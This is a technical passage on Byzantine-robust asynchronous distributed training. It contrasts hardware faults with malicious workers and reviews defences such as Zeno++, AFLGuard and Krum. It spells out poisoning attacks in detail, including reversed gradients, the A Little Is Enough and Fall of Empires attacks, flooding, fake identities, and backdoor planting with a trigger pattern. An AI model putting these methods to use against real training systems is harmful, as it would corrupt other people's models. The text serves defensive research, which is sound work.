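A checksum can also detect errors in matrix multiplication. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. In low-precision formats, ordinary rounding also makes the two sides differ, and Ma and colleagues could not detect faults reliably this way. Lei and colleagues got it to work by accumulating the sums in 32 bits. With bfloat16 sums, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected at similar rates. The method covers only some operations, and a different check caught 12 of the 18 incidents that Lei and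 colleagues reported. That check compares results that training already computes twice. Many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, so the second copy takes almost no extra computation. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the same redundancy.

**Checks for infinite values.** Checking a gradient for infinity or NaN takes almost no compute, but it misses huge finite values such as 3.4 × 10³⁶. Xia and colleagues tested such a check on a language model with about a billion parameters. When they corrupted ten values at a time, perplexity rose by 4.04 with or without the check, and by 4.03 with an alarm for sudden jumps in the loss. When they corrupted 100,000 values at a time, the unprotected run broke down. The infinity check prevented the breakdown, but perplexity still rose by 28.6.

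Norm clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c. With c = 1, a gradient that contains the entry 3.4 × 10³⁶ is scaled to length 1 and points almost entirely along that entry's coordinate. This discards the worker's useful information, but the loss rises by at most 0.004 in the running example.

In 32-bit arithmetic the outcome is usually different, because squaring 3.4 × 10³⁶ to compute the length overflows to infinity, and the scaling factor c/∞ is then 0. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this in their tests, where the whole gradient became zero and the optimiser took a step using only its momentum from earlier gradients. (If the corrupted entry is itself infinite, multiplying it by 0 gives NaN.) In synchronous training that clips after averaging, one worker's bit flip therefore discards every worker's gradient for that step, while an asynchronous server that clips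 each gradient separately loses only the corrupted one. Clipping does not correct errors that leave the length normal.

Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step when the size of the model update changes suddenly. With a burst of faults about every 100 steps, the final loss of their smallest model rose from 3.50 to 3.61. Recomputing brought it back to 3.50 and added about 1% to the running time. But they injected no faults during the recomputation. A chip that fails every time may return the same wrong answer twice, and a bug in the gradient code will produce the same error on any machine.

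This method also depends on detecting the error. In Xia and colleagues' test with ten corrupted values, it only cut the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 2.49, and it added 12% to the running time.

To catch a chip that repeats its errors, Zheng and colleagues replay the same computation on other machines and compare the results bit for bit. In their evaluation, this found every confirmed defective GPU, while standard hardware diagnostics found 30%. The replay needs the training data and identical software settings on both machines, so a server without the data cannot use this method.

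Xia and colleagues also reduce the damage without detecting errors, by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and dividing the gradient by 2¹⁵ afterwards. In between, the entry of 0.00002 from the earlier example becomes 0.66. Its exponent bit worth 16 is now 1, so the flip that used to enlarge the entry 65,536 times shrinks it instead. But the highest exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it is still dangerous. With 100,000 corrupted values at a time, the run that used only scaling ended in infinite values.

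### How robustness papers simulate accidents

Papers on Byzantine workers rarely inject faults like these. In the experiments of *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, whose method is called BASGD, the stand-in for an accident is a "random disturbance". The faulty worker replaces its gradient g with

g + noise, where the noise in each entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2‖g‖

A spread of 0.2 means that the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 0.2 times the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖. Over d entries, the noise has a length of about 0.2√d·‖g‖. BASGD's image classifier, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 parameters, so the noise is about 104 times as long as the gradient.

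In the one-step bound, with η = 0.1 (BASGD's initial learning rate), L = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the expected gain is 0.1 and the penalty is about 54. The bound guarantees that the loss falls on average only if η is below about 0.0002. Relative to the gradient, the noise is also about 2,000 times as long as the worst error that Ma and colleagues measured on real faulty machines.

The shape of the noise is also unrealistic. A flip in a finished gradient changes one entry, and the defects that Tyagi and colleagues simulated corrupted patches or rows of numbers. Real errors also need not average to zero. An exponent flip changes an entry's size but not its sign, so flips that enlarge a positive entry always push it upward. Tyagi and colleagues describe runs in which small systematic errors built up without a spike or a NaN.

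So the random disturbance is a severe test for a server with no defence, but probably an easy one for a server that compares gradients, because a vector 100 times too long can be detected by its length. A defence that passes this test may still miss errors of 5%, although the evidence above suggests that such errors usually do little harm.

Confusingly, some papers also use "bit-flipping" to mean sending a reversed gradient. BASGD's experiments include a worker that sends −10g, its true gradient reversed and enlarged ten times. Yang and Li call this a negative gradient attack and class it as malicious, but note that other papers, including the one on Zeno++, call it bit-flipping.

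Random bit flips would essentially never reverse a gradient and multiply it by ten. Reversing a ResNet-20 gradient means flipping the sign bit of all 270,000 entries and no other bit, and multiplying it by ten also requires a particular set of changes to the exponent and fraction bits. A circuit with a stuck sign bit would not reverse the gradient either, since it would give every entry the same sign. The most likely accidental cause of a fully reversed gradient is a sign error in the code.

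## What a malicious worker can do that an accident does not

A sign error in the code and a deliberate attack can both reverse a worker's gradient g. The sign error makes the worker send −g every time. An attacker can also make the reversed gradient ten times longer, disguise it as an ordinary one, coordinate it with other machines and choose when it arrives. Accidents sometimes have one of these features, but rarely several at once.

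### Choosing a direction

Suppose that a fraction p of the updates the server applies are −kg and the rest are the true gradient g. The average update is then

(1 − p)g − pkg = (1 − p(k + 1))g

It points uphill once p exceeds 1/(k + 1). Yang and Li's negative gradient attack, in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, has k = 10, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. Three attackers among 30 equally fast workers supply 10% of the updates, so they are enough. Here is the average update as a multiple of g:

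| Faulty workers out of 30 | Each sends −10g | Each sends −g | Each sends g plus zero-mean noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | −1.20 | 0.60 | 1 |

The third column shows the effect of a sign error. On one worker it reduces progress by 7%, and it would have to affect half the workers to stop training. The last column shows the random disturbance that Yang and Li use to represent an accident. The noise may require a lower learning rate, but the average update still points in the right direction even if every worker is noisy.

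The threshold assumes that all 30 gradients come from roughly the same model, which is true only if the learning rate is small. On the loss w²/2 without delay, 27 loyal updates and three malicious updates of −10g multiply w by 1.015 at η = 0.01, so the model moves slowly away from the minimum. At η = 0.1 they multiply w by 0.47, so the model moves toward the minimum, and the attack needs a fourth malicious worker.

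Norm clipping limits how much an attacker can scale up a reversed gradient, but does not prevent it entirely. If the server clips gradients to length 1 and the true gradient has shrunk to 0.1 late in training, an attacker can still send a reversed gradient ten times as long as the true one.

An attacker may also want something other than a high loss. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. The malicious workers taught the model to classify as 0 any image with a bright square in its top-left corner. The server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each gradient entry and averages the rest. Accuracy on normal images was 95.3%, against 96.1% without an attack, and the model labelled every image with the square as a 0. An accident is very unlikely to teach a model a hidden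 response to one particular pattern.

### Why averaging cannot stop even one attacker

A worker that knows the other gradients can control the result exactly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every server that combines gradients linearly, as F = λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ, with fixed weights that are not zero. Averaging is the case where every weight is 1/m. Let U be any vector the attacker wants:

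1. Worker m sends gₘ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₘ₋₁gₘ₋₁)/λₘ.
2. The other workers' terms cancel, so F = U.

If two loyal workers send 1 and 1.4, an attacker that wants the average of all three values to be −1 sends −5.4. Giving the attacker a small weight does not help, because it can send a proportionally larger value to compensate. The server could set the weight to zero, but only if it knew which worker was Byzantine.

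Plain asynchronous SGD is linear too. Over any stretch of training, the model moves by the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by −ηΛ(τ). The attacker needs even less knowledge here, because if it replies before the server applies another update, the current model is still the w it was just sent. It can then move the model to any w′ by sending (w − w′)/η. The flipped exponent bit from the previous section can also ruin the model in one step, but nobody chooses where the model ends up.

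Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to servers that apply a function f, such as clipping, to each gradient before averaging. They require a robust server to output exactly a whenever all loyal workers send a. If the one remaining worker also sends a, the output is f(a), so f(a) must equal a for every a. This means f changes nothing, and the server computes a plain average. Clipping can still limit the damage, but to meet this standard a server has to compare each gradient with something else.

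### Keeping to the direction

Random errors partly cancel over time. If each bad update moves a parameter by a distance s in a random direction, after 10,000 updates the parameter is about 100 × s from where it would have been. A malicious worker can push the same way every time, which moves it 10,000 × s.

Some accidental errors also persist. A defective chip may keep enlarging the same positive entry, as in the exponent flips described earlier. But the defect does not depend on the loss, so the error may become harmless or even helpful as the model changes, whereas an attacker can recompute the most harmful direction at every step.

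An attacker can use different workers to push the model at different steps. The threat model in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) allows the set of Byzantine workers to change at every step, so that none of them builds up a long bad record. Intermittent faults also come and go, but usually on the same machine.

### Coordinating several workers

A server can protect itself against one Byzantine worker by applying only the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show how two malicious workers can defeat this rule.

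Suppose a server picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Eight loyal workers send gradients of about 1, one attacker sends −98, and another sends −10. The average of all ten is about −10, and the sum of squared distances is smallest at the average, so the server picks −10. The first attacker's gradient is too extreme for the server to choose, but it moves the average to the second attacker's value.

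Accidents can also affect many workers at once. A bug in a shared software library may corrupt every gradient in the same way, leaving no majority of correct workers. This could do more damage than a few attackers, and comparing workers would not reveal it. But a shared bug does not give different workers different roles, as attackers can.

*Power to the Clients* (2025) describes colluding participants who try to remove everyone else's contribution from the final model while keeping their own. They succeed without seeing the other participants' data or updates.

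### Knowing the loyal gradients

The two standard omniscient attacks are Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes both in the same form, with every attacker sending the mean of the honest workers' gradients plus a multiple of an attack vector.

| Attack | What every attacker sends | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|
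| Fall of Empires | −ε × mean | The mean, reversed |
| A Little Is Enough | mean − z × standard deviation, in each entry | The standard deviation, reversed |

**Fall of Empires.** On a server that averages gradients, this attack works like the negated gradient and reverses the average once attackers make up more than 1/(ε + 1) of the workers. With Yang and Li's setting of ε = 6, that takes five of the 30 workers. The attack is designed to defeat robust aggregation. Many guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient, but the loss falls only if the two also point in similar directions. A result within 0.5 of the true gradient must point roughly the right way when the true gradient has length 1, but following it may increase the loss once that length has shrunk to 0.3.

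In an example from Xie and colleagues, three loyal workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which lies within the range of the loyal values, as a robust result should, but has the opposite sign from their mean.

Attackers can also provably make the median's update go uphill when they number just one fewer than the loyal workers and every entry of the mean gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1). Here σ is the standard deviation of that entry across loyal workers and h is the number of loyal workers. With 25 workers, 12 of them malicious, the limit is about 0.29σ. Training eventually falls below this limit, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum while the sampling noise remains.

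The attack needs a large ε to work against the median but a small one to work against Krum. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to fix the weakness that two colluders exploit. It scores each gradient by its squared distances to its m − r − 2 nearest neighbours and applies the gradient with the lowest score. With 25 workers and 11 attackers, each score is the sum of 12 squared distances. An attacker's gradient has ten identical copies at distance zero, so only two distances add to its score, while all 12 add to a loyal worker's score. If ε is small, those two distances are short and Krum picks the attackers' gradient. Both versions of the attack succeeded in Xie and colleagues' image-classification test with 25 workers.

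**A Little Is Enough.** Here the attackers want the median to land on their own value. With 30 workers, a majority is 16. Three attackers therefore need 13 loyal workers whose values lie even further out than theirs, which leaves the other 14 of the 27 loyal workers on the near side. If the loyal values follow a bell curve, the largest shift that achieves this is

z = Φ⁻¹((m − ⌊m/2 + 1⌋)/(m − r))

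where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share q of the values lie, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is Yang and Li's version of the formula:

| Attackers out of 30 | Loyal workers needed further out | Share on the near side | Permitted shift z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 14/27 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 10 | 14/24 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 4 | 14/18 | 0.76 |

The formula printed in Baruch and colleagues' paper divides by the total number of workers instead of the number of loyal ones, and it gives larger shifts, 0.17 and 0.43 for the first two rows.

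An outlier test does not catch such a shift, because the attackers are closer to the mean than the loyal workers are. A loyal gradient differs from the mean by about one standard deviation (σ) in each entry. In a model with 270,000 parameters, such as Yang and Li's ResNet-20, this adds up to a distance of about 520σ, if σ is the same for every entry. Six attackers with z = 0.21 are only 109σ from the mean. A filter that rejects the most distant gradients would reject those of loyal workers first.

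The damage accumulates because every update shifts each parameter in the same direction, until the true gradient has grown enough to balance the shift. On the loss w²/2, the model settles at w = zσ instead of 0, and a lower learning rate only slows its approach to that point. The bias can be large because the norm of the sampling noise is often much larger than that of the gradient. If it is ten times as large, a shift of 0.21σ per entry has about twice the norm of the true gradient.

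Baruch and colleagues measured the effect of shifts by applying them to all workers at once. A shift of 0.5σ cut the accuracy of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 28.4%. They tested defences with 51 workers and shifts of 1 to 1.5σ. Under Yang and Li's formula, 12 attackers could shift their gradients by only about 0.36σ, so those results probably overstate what such a group can do to a median. Plain averaging did better than every robust rule they tested, because 12 workers with a shift of 1.5σ move an average of 51 by only about 0.35σ. But the server can't rely on averaging, since one attacker could send a huge gradient instead.

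Steadiness also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because a server that keeps records can detect it. With 20% of participants malicious, a method in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) that builds a reputation for each participant over many rounds reached 67.3% accuracy under this attack, compared with 58.4% for Krum.

Both attacks come from synchronous training, where every loyal worker sends a gradient for the same model. Asynchronous training has no common step, so Yang and Li, and later Otsuka and colleagues, compute the attacks' mean and standard deviation from the last gradient that each loyal worker sent. These gradients were computed on different versions of the model, which adds to their spread, so longer delays let the attackers shift their gradients further without standing out.

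Yang and Li note that attackers in practice usually lack this knowledge, but plain asynchronous SGD reveals some of it. A worker can subtract the model it receives from the one it received before, divide by η and remove its own gradient to get the sum of the other gradients the server applied in between. This sum is nearly all that Fall of Empires needs, although it does not reveal the standard deviations.

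A Little Is Enough can also work without seeing the honest workers' gradients, so Baruch and colleagues call it non-omniscient. The malicious workers compute honest gradients on their own data and use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation. With six malicious workers, the estimated mean of each entry is off by about 0.41σ, twice the shift. But this error is random and partly cancels over many steps, while the shift stays the same.

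A malicious worker that knows what other workers send can use this to choose its own gradient. A faulty chip may happen to produce a gradient close to the mean, but its error does not depend on what other workers send.

### Adapting to the defence

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can tune the attack to it. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust training, includes self-tuning versions of both omniscient attacks. At each step, the program tries a range of strengths (ε or z) against the actual rule and the current honest gradients, and keeps the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean.

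Even the tuned attack may not be the worst case, because the tuning maximises distance at a single step and *Fall of Empires* shows that direction matters more. In one of the library's examples, with ten honest and two malicious workers whose data differed strongly, the trimmed mean withstood the tuned A Little Is Enough attack but performed worse under two others.

A defence that stops a simple attack can fail against one adapted to it. In *SecureAFL*, which proposes a rival method, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Kardam on clothing images with 20% of the workers malicious. The trained model's error rate was 18% when the malicious workers reversed their gradients, and 90%, the same as guessing, under an adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker always knows the defence, though in their weaker setting it cannot see the loyal workers' gradients. They also argue that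 a filter based on direction is easy to mislead, because an attacker can build harmful updates that are well aligned with whatever the server compares them to.

In asynchronous training, the attacker can also learn from the server's replies. If it sends a gradient immediately after receiving a model and gets the same model back, the server has rejected the gradient, and the attacker can try a weaker one.

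When a company screens its machines, it removes the hardware faults that its tests detect, so the remaining faults are the ones the tests miss. Those faults can look as if they had learned to evade the tests, but they are a milder problem than a malicious worker because they have not been optimised to do harm.

### Choosing when to send, and how often

A loyal worker has to compute a gradient before it can send one, but an attacker can make up a vector and reply immediately. Replying faster gives the attacker a larger share of the updates, and the uphill threshold depends on that share. With k = 10 and 29 equally fast loyal workers, a single attacker can turn training uphill by sending updates three times as often as each loyal worker.

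Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack. In their tests, five malicious workers sent between 33% and 94% of all updates, either repeating one fixed vector or sending a new random vector each time. The fixed vector pushes the model steadily in one direction. Random vectors cancel on average, but at a share of 94% only one update in 16 is useful. If the random vectors have length 10 and the true gradient has length 1, the one-step bound with L = 1 guarantees progress only if η is below about 0.0013.

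Flooding also makes loyal workers late, because every malicious update adds one to the delay of each gradient still under way. Take 15 equally fast loyal workers, whose gradients normally have a delay of 14. If the five attackers send 15 updates for each loyal one, which is a share of 94%, the delay rises to about 239. A server that multiplies gradients by 1/(1 + τ) would cut a loyal worker's weight from 1/15 to 1/240. The attackers' own gradients would have delays of about 4 and a weight of about 1/5. Dampening thus helps an attacker who floods the server. (Yang and Li warn that frequent senders easily defeat a server without data that updates the model at every arrival, and cite a similar proof by Damaskinos and colleagues. Otsuka and colleagues' own method does update at every arrival, but it gives repeated gradients from the same worker less and less weight.)

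A worker can have an effect similar to flooding by accident, just by being fast. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) describes how fast honest devices pull the shared model towards their own data because they contribute more often. This biases the model, but each gradient is still correct for the data it came from. A fault that makes a program keep resending one message would be closer to an attack.

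An attacker can also be slow on purpose. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists malicious participants who delay or skip their work to hold up training, and describes distinguishing them from honest slow devices as an open design problem. An attacker that replies promptly can also send a gradient that looks late, since a malicious update may resemble an honest one that has drifted because of staleness (*FRAIN to Train*, 2025).

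An attacker can exploit timing even when all the data are clean. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that changing only the order of training examples can damage a model or plant a backdoor in it. That attacker controlled the order of all the data, and a single worker controls far less. But an asynchronous server applies gradients in the order they arrive, so anyone who can delay messages on the network has some of the same power without corrupting any gradients.

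One of the faulty machines described in the previous section ended with an accuracy of 0% because its loss happened to spike near the end of training. An attacker can deliberately behave well until then and attack when the gradients are small and there is little time left to recover.

### Faking an identity

Defences that count workers, limit how often each one sends or keep a record of its past gradients all rely on knowing who sent what. Xie and colleagues point out in the Zeno++ paper that a Byzantine worker may also lie about its identity. A synchronous server can partly guard against this because it expects one gradient per worker in each round and can discard duplicates. An asynchronous server has no rounds, and fast workers legitimately send several gradients while slow ones send one, so a repeated name is not suspicious.

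An attacker can send gradients under false names. One machine posing as 31 workers can outvote 30 real ones in a median, and it can stay below any per-worker sending limit by spreading its gradients across the names. It can also send bad gradients under an honest worker's name, so that the server starts to distrust that worker.

Accidents can also confuse workers' identities. Two machines set up from copies of the same disk may report the same name, or a worker may restart under a new one. Either accident would muddle the server's records without giving one machine a majority.

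Cryptographic signatures stop a machine from posing as another registered worker, but they don't stop one person from registering many workers. A data centre can avoid this because its owner knows every machine, but a federated system that anyone can join needs another way to tell a thousand phones from one computer posing as them.

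## Why a server without training data cannot check a gradient

A server that holds a small set of clean training examples can test a gradient without knowing anything about its sender, by computing its own gradient on those examples and checking whether the two roughly agree. A server without examples has to judge each gradient by comparing it with other gradients, which arrive one at a time in asynchronous training.

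### Testing a gradient on trusted data

Xie and colleagues built Zeno++ around such a test:

1. The server computes a reference gradient v on a random sample of its trusted data.
2. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. The server applies g if η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε. Otherwise it discards g and leaves the model as it was.

The left side of the inequality estimates how much the step would lower the loss on the trusted data. It has the same two terms as the one-step bound, and if ρ equals Lη²/2 and v is up to date, it equals the decrease in loss that the bound guarantees. The tolerance ε lets in gradients that fall slightly short.

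Suppose v has length 1, and take Xie and colleagues' settings, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. The left side, or score, must then be at least −0.01:

| Gradient after rescaling | ⟨v, g⟩ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale but roughly aligned with v | 0.6 | 0.058 | Accepted |
| At right angles to v | 0 | −0.002 | Accepted |
| Slightly uphill | −0.08 | −0.010 | Just accepted |
| The stale gradient, reversed | −0.6 | −0.062 | Rejected |

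Rescaling provides much of the protection, because an attacker gains nothing by enlarging a gradient. It also reduces the harm from bad gradients that pass the test. A random vector usually passes, since in a model with many parameters it is almost at right angles to v, but after rescaling it moves the model no further than an ordinary step does.

The test's strictness changes during training because it depends on the length of v. Dividing the inequality by η‖v‖² shows that the cosine of the angle between g and v must be at least ρ/η − ε/‖v‖². When v has length 3, this limit is 0.009, so every uphill gradient fails. When v is shorter than about 0.31, the limit is below −1 and every gradient passes, including one pointing exactly opposite to v. Attackers who send most of the updates could then stop the model from improving further. In practice, sampling noise tends to keep v longer than the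 true gradient, and Xie and colleagues found that changing ε made little difference in their experiments.

### How well the test works

For their main experiments, Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers. They gave the server 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and split the rest at random among the workers. Gradients arrived with random delays of up to 15 updates in the hardest runs, and each malicious worker sent its true gradient multiplied by −10.

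With 4 malicious workers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended asynchronous SGD without an attack. With 8, it learned even more slowly but kept improving, while undefended training failed. Zeno++ also wrongly rejected about half of the loyal gradients. If all workers send equally often and 8 of them are malicious, the server applies only about one loyal gradient for every ten it receives.

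A server with 2,500 images could also ignore the workers and train on those images alone. Xie and colleagues tried this with the best learning rate they could find, and it did much worse than Zeno++. Checking needs less data than training because the server uses v only to decide whether to accept a gradient, while the information in the gradient comes from the workers' much larger datasets. Checking also takes little computation. The server used 128 images to refresh v every ten updates, whereas a worker used 128 for every gradient.

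Xie and colleagues' convergence proof would hold even if every worker were Byzantine, because the server applies only gradients that pass the test on its own data. However, the result is in terms of the number of accepted updates, so it gives no bound on how long the server has to wait for them. The proof also assumes that the gradient on the trusted data stays close to the gradient on the workers' data.

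### Other ways to use trusted data

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, dropped the rescaling and tested direction and length together. Their server accepts a gradient g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

They set λ to 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset, because a smaller λ would reject too many noisy gradients from loyal workers. With λ = 0.5, the server rejected many of these gradients and the model's error was high. Two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart, so with λ = 1.5 a gradient that has almost nothing in common with v still passes, provided it is not much longer than v.

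A λ above 1 also lets some reversed gradients through. The server rejects −10v, which is 11 times v's length away from v, but with λ = 1.5 it accepts −0.5v. If the loyal gradients average v, attackers who always send the worst reversal the server accepts can make the loss increase once they supply more than 1/λ of the updates, which is 67% for λ = 1.5 and 56% for λ = 1.8. Fang and colleagues prove that their method withstands any number of malicious workers, but this guarantee can hold only for λ below 1, because with a larger λ a network made up entirely of attackers could increase the loss.

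In tests by Fang and colleagues, AFLGuard did well with only 100 trusted examples. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of 40 workers malicious, its error rate rose from 26% without an attack to 36% under an attack adapted to it. The same attack raised Zeno++'s error rate from 41% to 82%, although the tests used a simplified Zeno++ that accepts any gradient with a positive inner product. On handwritten digits, training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave a 21% error rate, compared with 7% for AFLGuard under attack.

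*Sageflow*, by Park, Han and colleagues, uses public data on the server to test whole models instead of gradients. The server collects the models that arrive in a fixed period, groups them by age and runs each model on the data. It then checks for two kinds of attack. A model whose sign an attacker has reversed tends to make random predictions, so the server discards models with very uncertain predictions. A model trained on false labels makes confident but wrong predictions, so the server gives less weight to models with a high loss.

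In a test where some workers were slow and 20% were malicious, Sageflow reached 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an earlier version of Zeno++ ended at about 9%, no better than guessing. Because each worker held images from only two of the ten classes, an honest worker's update could score poorly on the server's balanced data, which may explain part of the gap.

### What trusted data cost

Storing training examples on the server conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, which is to let data stay on people's devices. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* warns that it raises the risk of privacy leaks and may be illegal in some applications. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) also objects, on privacy grounds, to assuming that the server has data.

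Fang and colleagues reply that a company can afford to collect and verify a small dataset. Their example is Google, which could collect text from its employees for a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. This avoids taking data from users, but employees may not write like the rest of the population. Gao and colleagues argue that trusted data matching the workers' data rarely exist in practice.

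A mismatch can do as much damage as an attack. Fang and colleagues varied the share of the trusted images that showed one particular digit, and measured the error rate with no malicious workers at all:

| Trusted images showing the same digit | Error with Zeno++ | Error with AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% | 6% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% |

AFLGuard's tolerance probably comes from its large λ, which makes the test depend mostly on length when v points in an unhelpful direction. It also benefited from another 200 clean examples, drawn from the same distribution as the workers' data, which Fang and colleagues used to choose λ. A server with badly mismatched data would not have those examples.

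Gao and colleagues retested all three methods with 50 workers, 20% of them malicious, and gave the server 100 clean examples taken from the workers' own data. The error rates under an adaptive attack were much higher on the harder dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | 23% | 32% | 48% | 83% |
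| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 43% | 85% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 81% | 56% | 93% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the server had about one example of each. Here Zeno++ did slightly better than AFLGuard under attack, the reverse of Fang and colleagues' result, so the ranking depends on the set-up. Gao and colleagues also made the workers' data less alike. Even simple attacks then sharply raised the error of both methods on clothing images, although the trusted examples still matched the workers' data as a whole. A reference gradient for the whole population can differ greatly from the gradient that a loyal worker with unusual data should send.

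Imperfect data can still help if the server also trains on them. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, gave the server 900 photographs from a different collection, which included no frogs, to help train a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to recognise frogs. The server discarded the half of the updates with the lowest scores on a test like that of Zeno++. It combined the rest with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and then trained briefly on its own photographs. The table gives the accuracy with and without each step:

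| Malicious workers | Neither step | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| 30% | 66% | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| 60% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 54% |

Filtering alone made results worse at 30%, presumably because it removed updates from loyal workers that the median could have used. Only filtering combined with the median still worked when most workers were malicious. Training on the server's photographs alone gave about 22% accuracy, so most of the final accuracy came from the workers. The experiment was synchronous, with 20 updates per round. An asynchronous server would first have to collect enough updates to take a median.

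Two other problems remain however well the data match. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if someone tampers with the trusted dataset. Park and colleagues note that their server has to see each worker's model, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a technique that lets the server see only the sum of the workers' contributions.

### Two stories that fit the same messages

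Without trusted data, the server can measure an incoming gradient's length and look for infinite values, but a wrong gradient may have an ordinary length. The server also cannot rely on waiting for a few more gradients and comparing them, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, they may all come from the same Byzantine worker.

More messages do not necessarily help either. Suppose the model is a single number w and there are two workers. Worker A sends gradients of the loss (w − 1)²/2, which is smallest at w = +1. Worker B sends gradients of (w + 1)²/2, which is smallest at w = −1. When the server sends out w, A replies w − 1 and B replies w + 1. At w = 0, the replies are −1 and +1.

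The aim is to fit the data of the loyal workers. The server's records are consistent with each of these stories:

| What happened | Whose data the model should fit | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| B is corrupted | A's | +1 |
| A is corrupted | B's | −1 |
| Neither is corrupted | Both | 0 |

A bug could cause the same corruption without an attacker. If B's true minimum is also at +1 and the bug reverses the sign of every target value in its data, B will send exactly these messages.

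Since the messages are the same in every story, any rule the server follows ends at the same w. That w is at least 1 away from at least one of +1 and −1, so in some story the model ends at least 1 away from where it should be, with a loss at least 0.5 above the minimum. Training for longer, lowering η or making random choices does not change this, because the server would still do the same, or have the same odds, in every story.

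The server cannot decide which gradient to trust by having the workers check each other. A reports that B's gradient would raise its loss, B reports the same about A's, and both reports are true if both workers are loyal. If the loss on the server's own trusted data had its minimum near +1, the server would accept A's gradient at w = 0 and reject B's, but it would learn only which worker's gradient fits its own data.

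### How differing data and late gradients widen the doubt

If the two workers drew their examples from the same data, their gradients would differ only by sampling noise. A large, lasting difference would show that one of them was corrupted, but not which one. A third worker could then outvote the corrupted one, if only one of the three was corrupted.

When the workers' data differ, a vote is less convincing. Suppose nine workers send gradients of the loss w²/2, which has its minimum at 0, and a tenth sends gradients of (w − 10)²/2. If the tenth worker is loyal, the average loss has its minimum at w = 1. If it is Byzantine, the right answer is 0. Even if the server knows that at most one worker is Byzantine, it cannot tell which case it is in, and any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. A median would settle at 0, which is safe against an attacker but, if the tenth worker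 is loyal, ignores the only worker with that kind of data.

Late gradients add uncertainty even when all workers have the same data. If a server knew the current gradient, it would still have to treat any gradient within LητG of it, the staleness bound, as possibly honest. In the running example, with L = 1, η = 0.1 and gradients of length 1, a delay of 20 puts the exact reversal of the current gradient within that range. Sampling noise widens the range further.

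The server can check a gradient better if it has recently received others computed on the same old model, but in asynchronous training there may be none. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences between data and between devices undermine two common substitutes for trusted data, which are checking whether models resemble each other and whether a worker's updates are consistent over time.

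### When one Byzantine worker is enough

Damaskinos and colleagues call a training method Byzantine-resilient if the gradient of the loss shrinks to zero, with probability 1, despite the Byzantine workers. They prove that no method can be resilient to even one Byzantine worker if both of the following are true:

- There is no limit on how late a gradient may be.
- There is no limit on how many gradients in a row the method accepts from the same worker.

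Their proof describes a single attacker that is faster than everyone else:

1. Since delays have no limit, the loyal workers' gradients may all still be under way for any number of updates.
2. The attacker replies at once each time, so every gradient that arrives during this period is its own.
3. The method may accept all of them, since it sets no limit on such runs.
4. The attacker can therefore steer the model wherever it likes, and training never converges.

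The third step needs support, because a method could accept long runs in general but reject harmful ones. The two-worker example provides it. Suppose the server receives gradients only from A, and they lead the model to +1. If A is loyal and B is a Byzantine worker that never replies, a resilient method has to take the model to +1. If A is Byzantine and B is loyal but very slow, the server receives the same messages and again takes the model to +1, where the gradient of B's loss is 2 instead of 0. Whenever one of B's gradients arrives, A can follow it with another long run.

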